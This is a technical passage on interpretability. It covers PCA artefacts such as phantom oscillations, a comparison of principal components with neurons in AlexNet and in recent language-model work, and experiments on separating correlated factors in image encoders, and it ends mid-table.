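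The second component can be large enough to look important. Suppose that all the neurons express the signal equally strongly, the signal is a Gaussian bump of width σ, the shifts have standard deviation s, and the recording is much longer than the bump. The second component then has about s²/(2σ²) times the variance of the first, which is 4.5% when σ is 100 milliseconds and s is 30 milliseconds. The approximation in step 3 fails for larger shifts, but there is an exact solution when the shifts are normally distributed. If s equals σ, the first four components account for about 73%, 20%, 5% and 1% of the variance, and each crosses zero once more than the one before.

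All of these components come from one signal. Kobak and colleagues nevertheless say that near-zero correlations between their components are to be expected of independent signals, and their supplement uses "independent" to mean that a covariance is zero. Their own derivation is a good reason to distinguish "independent" from "uncorrelated". They suggest that the artefact comes from pooling neurons from different sessions, because the onset of a response varies from one session to the next. The argument also appears in the later journal version, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*.

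In a less accidental case from the same recordings, three components follow the frequency of the first vibration: one while the animal feels it, one during the delay, and one during the second vibration. Components active at different times contribute nothing to each other's covariance, even if the same stimulus determines all three. The researchers had set the algorithm to look for components confined to one period each. Without that setting, these three would largely have merged.

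Neurons in an artificial network can also differ in timing. If one neuron in a language model responds at a closing bracket and another responds to the same bracket one token later, the same algebra applies, with token position in place of time.

### A common cause with private influences

The last of the four cases is linear. Let

s₁ = c + e₁ and s₂ = c + e₂,

where c, e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance one. Each neuron has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, the variance of c. PCA returns the scaled sum and difference:

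p = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 = 1.414c + 0.707e₁ + 0.707e₂

d = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 = 0.707e₁ − 0.707e₂

The two principal components have variances 3 and 1. Their covariance is half the variance of e₁ minus half the variance of e₂, which is zero. Raising e₁ by one unit raises both components by 0.707, so in this example PCA has spread the influence of e₁ from one neuron to two components.

Decorrelation recovers the common cause, c, better because the difference contains none of it. The sum has a correlation of 0.82 with c, the highest possible for any linear component. As in the earlier mixture of three sources in two neurons, no linear component can isolate any of the sources.

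The conclusion also holds when the two neurons have unequal variances. Whenever they are correlated, neither eigenvector lies along a neuron's axis, so any influence that acts on only one neuron affects both principal components.

### Phantom oscillations

Differences in timing are one cause of a more general artefact, in which principal components are shaped like sine waves even though the data do not oscillate. Shinn described it in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions that can produce it: noise, smoothness along a continuum such as time or space, and small shifts between observations. The waves can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies account for more variance. According to *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer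 and Kording, 2023), Shinn demonstrated the artefact by applying PCA to smooth, shifted signals of limited duration, which are common in recordings of brains and behaviour.

Smoothed noise is enough to produce the whole pattern. Take nine independent noise values with variance one, and add each to the next to make a series of eight numbers:

w₁ = n₁ + n₂, w₂ = n₂ + n₃, …, w₈ = n₈ + n₉.

Every number in the series has variance 2, covariance 1 with its immediate neighbours, and covariance 0 with the rest. The eigenvectors of this covariance matrix are exact sine waves. Entry j of eigenvector k is proportional to sin(πjk/9), and the variance along that eigenvector is 2 + 2cos(πk/9).

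| Component | Shape | Variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Half a cycle | 3.88 | 24% |
| 2 | One cycle | 3.53 | 22% |
| 3 | One and a half cycles | 3.00 | 19% |
| 4 | Two cycles | 2.35 | 15% |
| 8 | Changes sign at every step | 0.12 | 0.8% |

Nothing in the noise oscillates, and each noise value contributes to at least four of the eight components. A large new sample will not reveal the artefact, because it gives the same waves. When two sources have equal variances, the axes rotate with a new sample, but here the variances all differ and the waves are eigenvectors of the true covariance matrix.

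Shifts of any size have a similar effect. The blogger Konstantin (2012) ran PCA on shifted copies of one signal. The top components were waves with four and seven cycles, the strongest frequencies in the original signal. If the copies wrap around at the ends and every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two time points depends only on the gap between them, and sines and cosines are eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix. A copy's scores on the sine and cosine of one frequency are then the sine and cosine of a single angle, which the shift determines. Each frequency's pair of scores therefore traces the circle described earlier, and the size of the shift is the one source behind all of the components.

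Researchers have found these shapes in several fields. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes looping curves in snapshots of a neural network's parameters during training, and periodic effects in a 1994 book on human genetics that used PCA. Activations that accumulate from layer to layer in a language model can be misread in the same way. *The purposeful drunkard* explains that if these activations drift like a random walk, a plot of their top components can look highly structured even though one has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. The essay recommends a "blanket suspicion" of such plots.

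Dyer and Kording show three datasets with the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Very different processes can share their low-frequency content, so the components are poor evidence of which process produced the data. They think more flexible methods sometimes do better, but these can also produce structure that is not there. For example, one method designed to find rotating patterns in brain activity has found them where none exist.

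### Telling real structure from the artefact

Kitouni and colleagues trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learns a vector for each number, and the top principal components of these vectors trace out a helix, in which one component rises steadily with the number of protons while two others go round in a circle. Smoothness along a continuum could produce both the slow trend and the pair of waves, so the researchers had good reason to worry about phantom oscillations. Token position in GPT-2 is also such a continuum.

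The researchers' first check keeps only the top k components at one layer, sets the others to zero, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. This shows that the network uses the space these components span. The check is weaker evidence about the components themselves, because any rotation of them within that space would give the same result. Phantom oscillations could also pass the check, since they capture a lot of variance. The first four waves in the noise example account for 80% of it.

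They also argue that the components have structure that the artefact would not produce. One of the first three components of the proton vectors separates even numbers from odd ones. This argument is more convincing, because a pattern that changes sign at every step has the highest possible frequency, so smoothness should put it last, as in the table above. Nuclei with even and odd proton numbers also differ physically, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

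The best evidence comes from an intervention in which Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the vectors, changed its shape and fed the altered vectors back into the network. Stretching the helix by 20% shifted the predictions by a roughly constant amount when they were plotted relative to the total number of particles. Changing the radius by half made the arcs in the predictions sharper or flatter, and doubling the frequency produced twice as many arcs. The helix also appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy, which smoothness of the inputs alone would not explain. However, the helix is not necessary, since a network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had somewhat comparable test performance and arranged its vectors in a continuous shape that was not a helix.

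The helix is real, but its components have only one source, the number of protons. Their effects are partly separate, since moving along the axis of the helix changed the overall level of the predictions but left the pattern around the circle stable. Components that share a source can therefore act as different mechanisms, at least approximately.

### Are the sum and the difference the natural variables?

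PCA is arguably right to return the sum and difference of two correlated variables. Children's age and height are strongly correlated, and PCA turns them into one direction for being older and taller and another for being tall or short for one's age. This may be closer to how people think than two separate measurements are. Someone who imagines a ten-year-old imagines a child about 140 centimetres tall, and would be shocked to meet one who was two metres tall. People also expect weight to go with size, so the weight of a small tungsten cube surprises them even after a warning. A composite variable with a small correction is an efficient code, so a language model might learn it.

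The claim about efficiency is correct. If age and height each have variance one and a correlation of 0.9, their sum and difference (both divided by √2) have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so the sum alone accounts for 95% of the total variance.

The sum also roughly tracks a real source, the passage of time. When a child ages by one standard deviation and grows by the expected 0.9 standard deviations, the sum rises by 1.34 and the difference (height minus age) falls by only 0.07. But a medical treatment that adds one standard deviation of height at the same age raises both components by 0.71.

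The difference component only approximates height for age. A child two standard deviations above the average age has an expected height 1.8 standard deviations above average. If the child is exactly that tall, the difference component is −0.14, or 0.45 of its standard deviations below zero, which would suggest that the child is short for their age. The correct measure of height for age is height minus 0.9 times age. It has zero covariance with age, so the two are also a decorrelated pair. This pair is better because growing older at the normal rate changes only age, and the treatment changes only height for age.

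Covariance gives no reason to choose that pair. Height and "age minus 0.9 times height" are also uncorrelated, but the treatment and the passage of time each change both of them. Choosing between the two pairs requires knowing that age affects height and not the other way round.

The composite also depends on the units. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 3 years and heights of 20 centimetres. With age in years, the first principal component has weights of 0.13 on age and 0.99 on height. With age in months, the weights are 0.89 and 0.46. It is hard to call a concept natural if it changes with the units, although standardising the measurements first removes this particular problem.

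Whether uncorrelated components of a neural network's activations are separate mechanisms depends on what the later layers respond to. Let s₁ and s₂ be the responses of two neighbouring light detectors, and suppose that one later neuron responds to their sum, the overall brightness, and another to their difference, an edge. The sum and the difference are then separate mechanisms, even though an influence on only one detector affects both. If the two later neurons instead respond to s₁ and s₂ individually, the original neurons are the better description. The covariance matrix of s₁ and s₂ is the same in both networks, so it can't distinguish them. Researchers can test in image encoders whether uncorrelated components are separate mechanisms by deliberately correlating factors such as shape and colour.

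### Tests for a shared source

Correlating the squares of two components is the test that takes the least computation, and it detects several of the dependencies above. Another test is to train a nonlinear model to predict one component from the other. The table shows the results of both tests on exact versions of the examples.

| Components | Correlation between their squares | Share of the second's variance that the first can predict | Effect of changing a shared source |
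| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and x² − 1, x standard normal | 0.76 | 100% | Changing x generally moves both |
| cos θ and sin θ, θ uniform | −1 | 0% | Turning θ generally moves both |
| gn₁ and gn₂, g equal to 1 or 3, n₁ and n₂ Gaussian | 0.16 | 0% | Raising g enlarges both |
| Sum and difference of c + e₁ and c + e₂, all Gaussian | 0 | 0% | Raising e₁ raises both |

Predicting one component from another can fail even when a single variable determines both. If the cosine of an angle is 0.6, the sine could be 0.8 or −0.8, so the best guess for the sine is always zero. The direction of prediction also matters, because x determines x² − 1, but x² − 1 doesn't help predict x. Predicting the second component's magnitude as well as its value is safer. A classifier trained to distinguish real pairs of scores from shuffled ones is more general still, since it can in principle detect any kind of dependence.

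Both tests produce many false positives when a layer has many components. With 768 components there are 294,528 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold nearly 15,000 of them would appear dependent by chance.

When components follow an order, such as time or token position, it helps to compare them at different lags. A Gaussian bump and its derivative have zero correlation at the same moment, but in a long recording their correlation reaches a magnitude of 0.61 when one is shifted by about 1.4 times the bump's standard deviation. To check for phantom oscillations, one can run PCA on random data with the same smoothness. If the same waves appear in the same order, the waves in the original data are not evidence of anything beyond smoothness.

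The remaining test is to vary the suspected source and see which components change with it. An experimenter can show a classifier the same photograph at several contrasts, or the same object at several angles. Nothing else about the input has to change in these cases, but it is harder to isolate the source in text, because moving a sentence ten tokens later means putting ten other tokens in front of it.

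In the Gaussian version of the common-cause example, the sum and difference are fully independent, so this is the only one of the three tests that can work. Raising e₁ still changes both components, while raising c changes only the sum.

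## AlexNet: principal components compared with neurons

Principal components may mix several sources and still be a better way to study a trained network than its neurons are. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020; final version 2025) argues that this is true of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The paper looks for explanations that accurately reflect what the network does (completeness) and that people can understand (interpretability). A layer's equation is perfectly complete, but hardly anyone could make sense of it. The paper claims that the most important principal components are both more complete and more interpretable than the most important neurons.

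### Computing and visualising the components

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, so it produces one vector per position, with one entry for each filter. Dey and colleagues took the vector at one random position in each ImageNet image they sampled, and counted each entry as a "neuron". Fully connected layers have no positions, so they took the whole vector. They used the values from before each layer's nonlinear function and ran PCA on each layer separately.

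To show what changes along a component, they chose points between the lowest and highest scores in the data, found the image patches whose activations lay closest to each point, and arranged them in a row. If a component tracked the angle of an edge, for example, the row would show an edge gradually turning. They did the same for neurons. A common alternative is to look for images that most strongly activate a direction, but this makes it harder to isolate that direction's effect.

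### Variance and ablation

In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the top 42 principal components (1%) account for 80% of the variance. It takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons (68%) to account for the same share.

The principal components had to do at least as well as the neurons in this comparison, because no set of 42 perpendicular directions captures more variance than the top 42 components. But the components would do no better if the neurons were uncorrelated, so a gap this large means that many of the neurons vary together.

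A direction with high variance may not affect a network's output, so the result of the ablation experiment was not obvious in advance. Dey and colleagues removed more and more directions from a layer, starting with those of highest variance, and measured how often the network's top guess was correct on ImageNet's validation images. In most of AlexNet's layers, removing the highest-variance components lowered accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons did.

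Suppose, for example, that 100 neurons all respond to fur, and that each neuron's activation is the fur signal plus independent noise, with the signal and each neuron's noise having variance one. The average of the 100 neurons has a correlation of 0.995 with the fur signal. Removing 42 neurons lowers this only to 0.991, because the other 58 still respond to fur. The first principal component weights all 100 neurons equally, so removing it removes the fur signal from every neuron. Ablating a few neurons can therefore make a network seem much less dependent on a signal that many neurons share than it is.

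The comparison is uneven, however, because removing equal numbers of components and neurons disturbs the activations by very different amounts. In the first fully connected layer, the 42 components each hold 1.9% of the variance on average, and the 2,782 neurons each hold 0.03%. Ablations that remove equal amounts of variance would show whether components still matter more.

Variance may also be a poor way to choose which neurons to remove. Arora and colleagues built a method for finding causal circuits among the neurons of language models. Neurons chosen for their effect on the output would be a stronger baseline to compare with the principal components.

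### The user study

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two versions of the row of patches for each component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled. The participants had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

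The task has a right answer, so it is more objective than asking researchers whether a picture looks meaningful to them. But participants did not have to name what was changing or judge whether only one thing was. If the fur got thicker along a row while the background got greener, people could easily tell the correct order from the shuffled one, even though the component mixed two sources.

The way of choosing patches may also favour components. If a point differs from the average activation μ only along the direction u, it can be written as μ + tu. Its squared distance from an activation x is

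(uᵀx̃ − t)² + (the squared length of the rest of x̃),

where x̃ is x minus the average. A direction with 0.03% of the variance has little influence on this distance. The closest patches will mostly be those that are near average in every other respect, and the same few patches may be closest to several points in the row. Shuffling such a row makes little visible difference, so a neuron with a clear meaning could still do badly in this study. A direction with 1.9% of the variance has a better chance of producing a visible order.

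### Why an important component need not be one mechanism

Together, the experiments are good evidence that a small number of principal components account for much of what AlexNet needs to classify images, and that people can see an order more easily in visualisations of components than in those of neurons. They do not show that each component is one mechanism.

In the fur example, suppose 50 of the 100 neurons also respond to pointed ears, as strongly as to fur, and the two signals are independent. Apart from the noise, the top two principal components are then the same mixtures as in the two-neuron example. The first has a correlation of about 0.85 with fur and 0.52 with ears. If one mechanism in the later layers responds to fur and another to ears, removing the first component damages both mechanisms, and removing the second as well destroys what is left of them. Accuracy could fall just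 as steeply if one component represented only fur and the other only ears.

Cumulative ablation cannot distinguish these cases because it measures the effect of removing the whole space that the components span. Removing any other full set of axes for that space would give the same accuracy. A better test would remove one component at a time and record which of the 1,000 categories lose accuracy.

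The same five researchers had already found that PCA can miss a known factor (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*). They built a bank of 28 Gabor filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). Gabor filters respond to stripes and edges much as filters in the early layers of image classifiers do. They ran PCA and ICA on the bank's activations, generated images for points along each component, and looked for the three factors. They then did the same for the first two layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, where they expected to find three similar factors and four colour contrasts.

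| Activations | Factors to find | Found with PCA | Found with ICA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gabor filter bank | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| InceptionV1, first layer | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| InceptionV1, second layer | 7 | 6 | 7 |

In the filter bank, PCA did not recover the angle. The researchers suggest that this may be because PCA's components must be perpendicular, which is also why PCA fails in the two-neuron example. The evidence is modest because they interpreted the images themselves and knew which factors they hoped to find, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

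The researchers also acknowledge that PCA gives only a linear view of curved sets of activations, and they consider it far from the ideal decomposition. Two components that come from a single angle, like the cosine and sine above, might both produce visibly ordered rows of patches, and removing both might lower accuracy. The researchers see this limitation as a reason to try nonlinear methods such as sparse autoencoders.

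### The case for neurons in 2026

The AlexNet study concludes that explanations of networks like AlexNet should avoid neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata comes close to the opposite conclusion about neural networks in general, though he calls it a working hypothesis.

Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a standard example of a network using one neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These extra cases make his description more convincing than one that fits only cats and cars.

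Cammarata originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He now attributes this to weak tools and to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is the audit of Qwen3-32B. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, about 7% of neuron poles had two related jobs, he could not yet explain 2–4%, and the rest had one main job. A "job" can be broad. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. Neel Nanda understandably finds this definition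 of a single meaning too loose.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic tested both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

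Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

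In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, his Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) report that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. To test sparsity, they kept the most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. In one Qwen model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

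inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, 21.5% for the largest against 37.9% for the smallest. But the number of neurons went up about twentyfold. A typical neuron may be easy to describe, and yet an explanation of a single prediction by a large model could still involve a very long list of them.

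### Whether the findings conflict

The AlexNet results and the 2026 results mostly concern different networks and criteria, so both can be right. Both also suggest that information is spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons to disrupt a fact, and removing a few neurons from AlexNet often does less damage than removing a few principal components. Dey and colleagues see this as a reason to stop using individual neurons as the unit of analysis, while Shone and Dunlap think the information can still be read neuron by neuron.

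The criteria differ most in how they treat neurons that are rarely active. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while another fluctuates on every input with a variance of 1. The first neuron's variance is only about 0.1, so a ranking by variance puts it far down the list, even if it determines the output whenever it fires. The 42 components of AlexNet's layer are the same for every picture, whereas the sparsity test in language models can keep a different set of neurons for every token. A layer can have both a few directions that account for most of its variance and many neurons that matter only occasionally.

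The network's age could also explain some of the difference. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and if Cammarata is right about the flaws in early architectures, neurons in AlexNet's late layers should be hard to interpret. This fits the large advantage for components in the first two fully connected layers, but it doesn't explain the equally notable advantage in the second convolutional layer, near the start of the network. Researchers could run the same user study on the neurons and components of a modern network to find out how much of the difference comes from AlexNet itself.

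Neurons also have an advantage over principal components that the AlexNet experiments do not measure. The nonlinear function after each hidden layer acts on every neuron separately, replacing negative values with zero, so changing one neuron at this step affects only its own output. The effect of changing one component, however, can depend on another component, even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron's value before this step is p + d, the sum of two component scores. If p is 1 and d is 0, raising p by one raises the neuron's output from 1 to 2. If d is −2, the same change has no effect, because the output is 0 both before and after. The next layer combines the outputs of many neurons, so even neurons are guaranteed to stay separate for only one step.

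## Image encoders with correlated factors

We don't know the true sources behind the photographs that AlexNet classifies, so we can't check whether a component has recovered one. Leemann and colleagues, who adapted the PCA and ICA theorems given earlier, avoided this problem by training encoders on computer-generated images, where the program sets every source (researchers call these "factors") explicitly. They made two factors correlated and then compared five sets of axes: the encoder's own, PCA's, ICA's, and those from two new methods that use the encoder's response to individual pixels.

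### Six factors, two of them correlated

The main dataset is Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), or Shapes3D. It contains 480,000 small images, each showing one object in a room. The six factors are the colours of the floor, the wall and the object (10 values each), the object's size (8) and shape (4), and the orientation (15). Every combination occurs exactly once, so the factors are independent in the full dataset.

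To correlate two factors, Leemann and colleagues resampled the images with a formula from Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a pair of values is

p(z₁, z₂) ∝ exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/(2s²)),

so a smaller s gives a stronger correlation. For two ten-valued colours, this works out to a correlation of about 0.46 at s = 0.4, the setting for the main experiment, and about 0.81 at s = 0.2. The three correlated pairs were floor and wall colour (the paper calls the wall the background), orientation and wall colour, and orientation and size.

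The encoders were variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE compresses each image into a short vector, the embedding, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training penalises embeddings whose entries deviate from independent standard normal variables. BetaVAE gives this penalty more weight, FactorVAE and BetaTCVAE add weight to the part that measures dependence between entries, and DipVAE pushes the covariance matrix of the embedding towards the identity. All four are designed to put each factor on its own axis, so the axes of their embeddings are a much stronger baseline than the neurons of an ordinary network.

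Correlated factors undermine this aim. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on such data. They also proved that if the factors are dependent and the model assumes independent entries, the model can match the data perfectly only by mixing factors, because an unmixed model would assign probability to combinations that the data lack. In their best-scoring model for one strongly correlated pair, object size and viewing angle, two entries roughly tracked the sum and difference of the factors, which is what PCA returns for two correlated variables.

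### The DCI score

Leemann and colleagues measured success with a score called DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness), from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The disentanglement part, which Leemann and colleagues describe in their appendix, works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict each of the K factors from all the components, and record how important component i was for predicting factor j. Call this Rᵢⱼ.
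2. Divide each component's importances by their sum to get Pᵢⱼ, which adds up to 1 over the factors.
3. Compute Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ. This is 1 if the component is important for one factor only and 0 if it is equally important for all of them.
4. Average Dᵢ over the components, giving more weight to those with greater total importance.

The score can stay fairly high for mixed components when there are many factors. A component that is equally important for two of six factors still gets 0.61. If two of six components each mixed the same two factors evenly and the other four were perfect, the overall score would be 0.87. A small difference in DCI can therefore reflect a large difference in how well a method separates one pair of factors.

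Correlated data can also distort the score. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the score on artificial encoders and found that it penalises correlation among the factors. Leemann and colleagues had guarded against this by fitting every method on the correlated images and computing the scores on the full, uncorrelated dataset.

However, the disentanglement score can be high even when several components represent the same factor. When Joshi and colleagues represented each factor by several components, such as its sine and cosine, the score stayed near 1 because each component still predicted only one factor. Eastwood and Williams had seen a similar pattern in trained encoders, where several components resembled sines and cosines of the object's viewing angle.

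### PCA scores badly even without correlation

The table gives the average DCI over five training runs, with floor and wall colour either uncorrelated or correlated at s = 0.4.

| Encoder | Own axes, uncorrelated | PCA, uncorrelated | ICA, uncorrelated | Own axes, correlated | PCA, correlated | ICA, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BetaVAE | 0.650 | 0.357 | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 |
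| FactorVAE | 0.651 | 0.484 | 0.390 | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.504 | 0.396 | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 |
| DipVAE | 0.868 | 0.215 | 0.870 | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 |

With correlated factors, PCA scored below the encoder's own axes in all twelve settings (four encoders and three pairs of factors), by 0.25 on average. The gap was smallest for FactorVAE with orientation and wall colour, where PCA scored 0.474 and the encoder's own axes scored 0.502, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

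PCA's components are uncorrelated by construction, so they cannot equal two correlated factors. But PCA also did badly when the factors were independent, so the more likely cause is the equal-variance problem from the two-neuron example. The training penalties push the entries of the embedding towards equal variances, which makes PCA's axes close to arbitrary. This is clearest for DipVAE, whose training comes close to whitening the embedding. When the factors were independent, DipVAE's own axes scored higher than those of any other encoder, while PCA scored lower on DipVAE than on any other encoder. ICA, which uses more than the covariance, did as well as DipVAE's own axes.

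Requiring right angles is probably a problem too. Leemann and colleagues changed one factor at a time in the input to an encoder trained on correlated data, and recorded how the embedding moved. Changing each factor moved the embedding along an almost straight line, but these lines were not all at right angles to each other.

ICA depends more on whether its assumptions hold. When the factors were uncorrelated, it did well for every encoder except FactorVAE. When they were correlated, it beat the encoder's own axes in only two of the twelve settings. For FactorVAE, it did worse than PCA on all three pairs.

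PCA's disadvantage also depends somewhat on the score. Leemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other scores. On one of them, the mutual information gap, PCA again scored lower than the encoder's own axes in all twelve settings. On the other two, PCA scored higher in three of the twelve.

### Disjoint and independent mechanisms

The two new methods start from the way factors affect images. Let g be the process that turns factor values z into an image, and let f be the encoder, so the embedding is e = f(g(z)). The Jacobian J_g has one column per factor, which lists how fast each pixel changes as that factor changes. Leemann and colleagues consider two conditions on it:

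- **Disjoint mechanisms:** no pixel responds to more than one factor. In symbols, |J_g|ᵀ|J_g| is diagonal, where |·| takes the absolute value of every entry. The pixels that a factor controls may differ from image to image.
- **Independent mechanisms:** the columns of J_g are at right angles, so J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal. Two factors may affect the same pixels if the products of their effects add up to zero.

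Here "mechanism" means the way a factor affects the image, not a part of the network. For example, thickening a white bar brightens the pixels along both its edges, while moving it up brightens those along the top edge and darkens those along the bottom. Both effects change the same pixels, but the changes are orthogonal as vectors. Gresele and colleagues, who proposed this orthogonality condition, motivate it with the example of microphones recording several people talking at a party. Each speaker's position affects the recordings, and there is no reason to expect the speakers to have fine-tuned their positions to one another.

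In practice, researchers have the encoder but not g. The method for disjoint mechanisms therefore works from the encoder's side:

1. Assume that the embedding is a linear mixture of the factors, e = Dz with D invertible, and that the encoder does not respond to pixel changes that no factor could cause.
2. Compute the encoder's Jacobian J_f for an image. It has one row per entry of the embedding, listing how sensitive that entry is to each pixel.
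3. Suppose a matrix M undoes the mixing, so that Me = z. By the chain rule, MJ_fJ_g is then the identity matrix, so row k of MJ_f is at right angles to the effect of every factor except factor k. By the second assumption, the row is also a combination of the factors' effects. Those effects are at right angles to one another, so the row must be a rescaled copy of the effect of factor k.
4. The rows of MJ_f are therefore disjoint, just like the columns of J_g. Leemann and colleagues prove the converse, that any invertible M that makes the rows disjoint returns the factors, up to order and scale.

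In the two-neuron example, e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₂. If z₁ controls the floor pixels of an image and z₂ controls the wall pixels, then e₁ is sensitive to both regions and e₂ only to the wall. Subtracting e₂ from e₁ removes the shared sensitivity to the wall and leaves z₁. One floor pixel and one wall pixel in a single image are enough to find this solution.

The calculation does not depend on the correlation between z₁ and z₂, because that correlation affects how often each image occurs, while J_f describes how the encoder's output would change if a pixel in a given image changed. The theorem therefore makes no assumption about how the factors are distributed, and even correlated Gaussian factors are identifiable.

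Real gradients are noisy, so Leemann and colleagues look for an approximate solution by minimising

L(M) = E‖R(x)R(x)ᵀ − I‖²,

where E is the average over images x, R(x) is the matrix MJ_f(x) after taking absolute values and scaling each row to length one, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Each off-diagonal entry of RRᵀ measures how much two components' sensitive pixels overlap. Leaving out the absolute values gives the loss for independent mechanisms.

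Orthogonal rows alone do not determine the axes for independent mechanisms. If two orthogonal rows have equal length, they stay orthogonal under any rotation that mixes them, which is the same problem that PCA has with equal variances. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky split into "left sky" and "right sky", which could equally well be split into "upper sky" and "lower sky". Their remedy requires two images between which the squared length of each factor's row changes by a different ratio, similar to the change of conditions that identified Gaussian sources earlier. Their exact solution follows the same steps, with J_fJ_fᵀ in place of the covariance matrix. It whitens using the first image, then takes the eigenvectors for the second.

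### Tests on bars and rooms

Leemann and colleagues tested the theorems on two artificial datasets for which they could calculate a faithful encoder exactly, then scrambled the encoder's output with a random matrix. In FourBars, three bars vary from black to white and a fourth moves up and down. The affected regions are disjoint, but the squared gradient lengths never change by different ratios. In ColorBar, a single bar changes in colour, width and position, so the effects overlap but are at right angles, and the ratios do differ. As predicted, only the disjoint criterion recovered the factors of FourBars (with a perfect DCI of 1), and only the independent criterion worked on ColorBar. This confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how the criteria perform on trained encoders.

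Shapes3D is a harder test because it meets both conditions only roughly. With floor and wall colour correlated, the disjoint method raised BetaVAE's score from 0.497 to 0.641, and the independent method raised it to 0.617. The disjoint method beat the encoder's own axes in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was FactorVAE with orientation and size correlated, where the encoder's own axes scored 0.712, the independent method 0.595, and the disjoint method and PCA both 0.556.

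The average gain for the disjoint method over the twelve settings was only about 0.05, far less than the 29% improvement in the best case might suggest. But all six factors enter that score, and most of them were never correlated. Computing the score on floor and wall colour alone gives a clearer view:

| Encoder | Own axes | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
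| BetaVAE | 0.579 | 0.291 | 0.435 | 0.738 | 0.868 |
| FactorVAE | 0.684 | 0.526 | 0.363 | 0.779 | 0.847 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.589 | 0.388 | 0.609 | 0.876 | 0.754 |
| DipVAE | 0.615 | 0.429 | 0.585 | 0.798 | 0.782 |

When Leemann and colleagues drew the factors from a Gaussian distribution, both methods scored about 0.145 higher than BetaVAE's own axes up to a correlation of 0.85. Beyond that the advantage disappeared, possibly because the encoder had merged the two colours into one direction, in which case no change of axes could separate them.

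### A classifier, a robot arm and birds

Training a classifier, unlike training a VAE, does not encourage separate axes. Leemann and colleagues trained a small classifier with a six-entry embedding to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes. The class was determined by four factors, each reduced to two values: object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation.

| Axes | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
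| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
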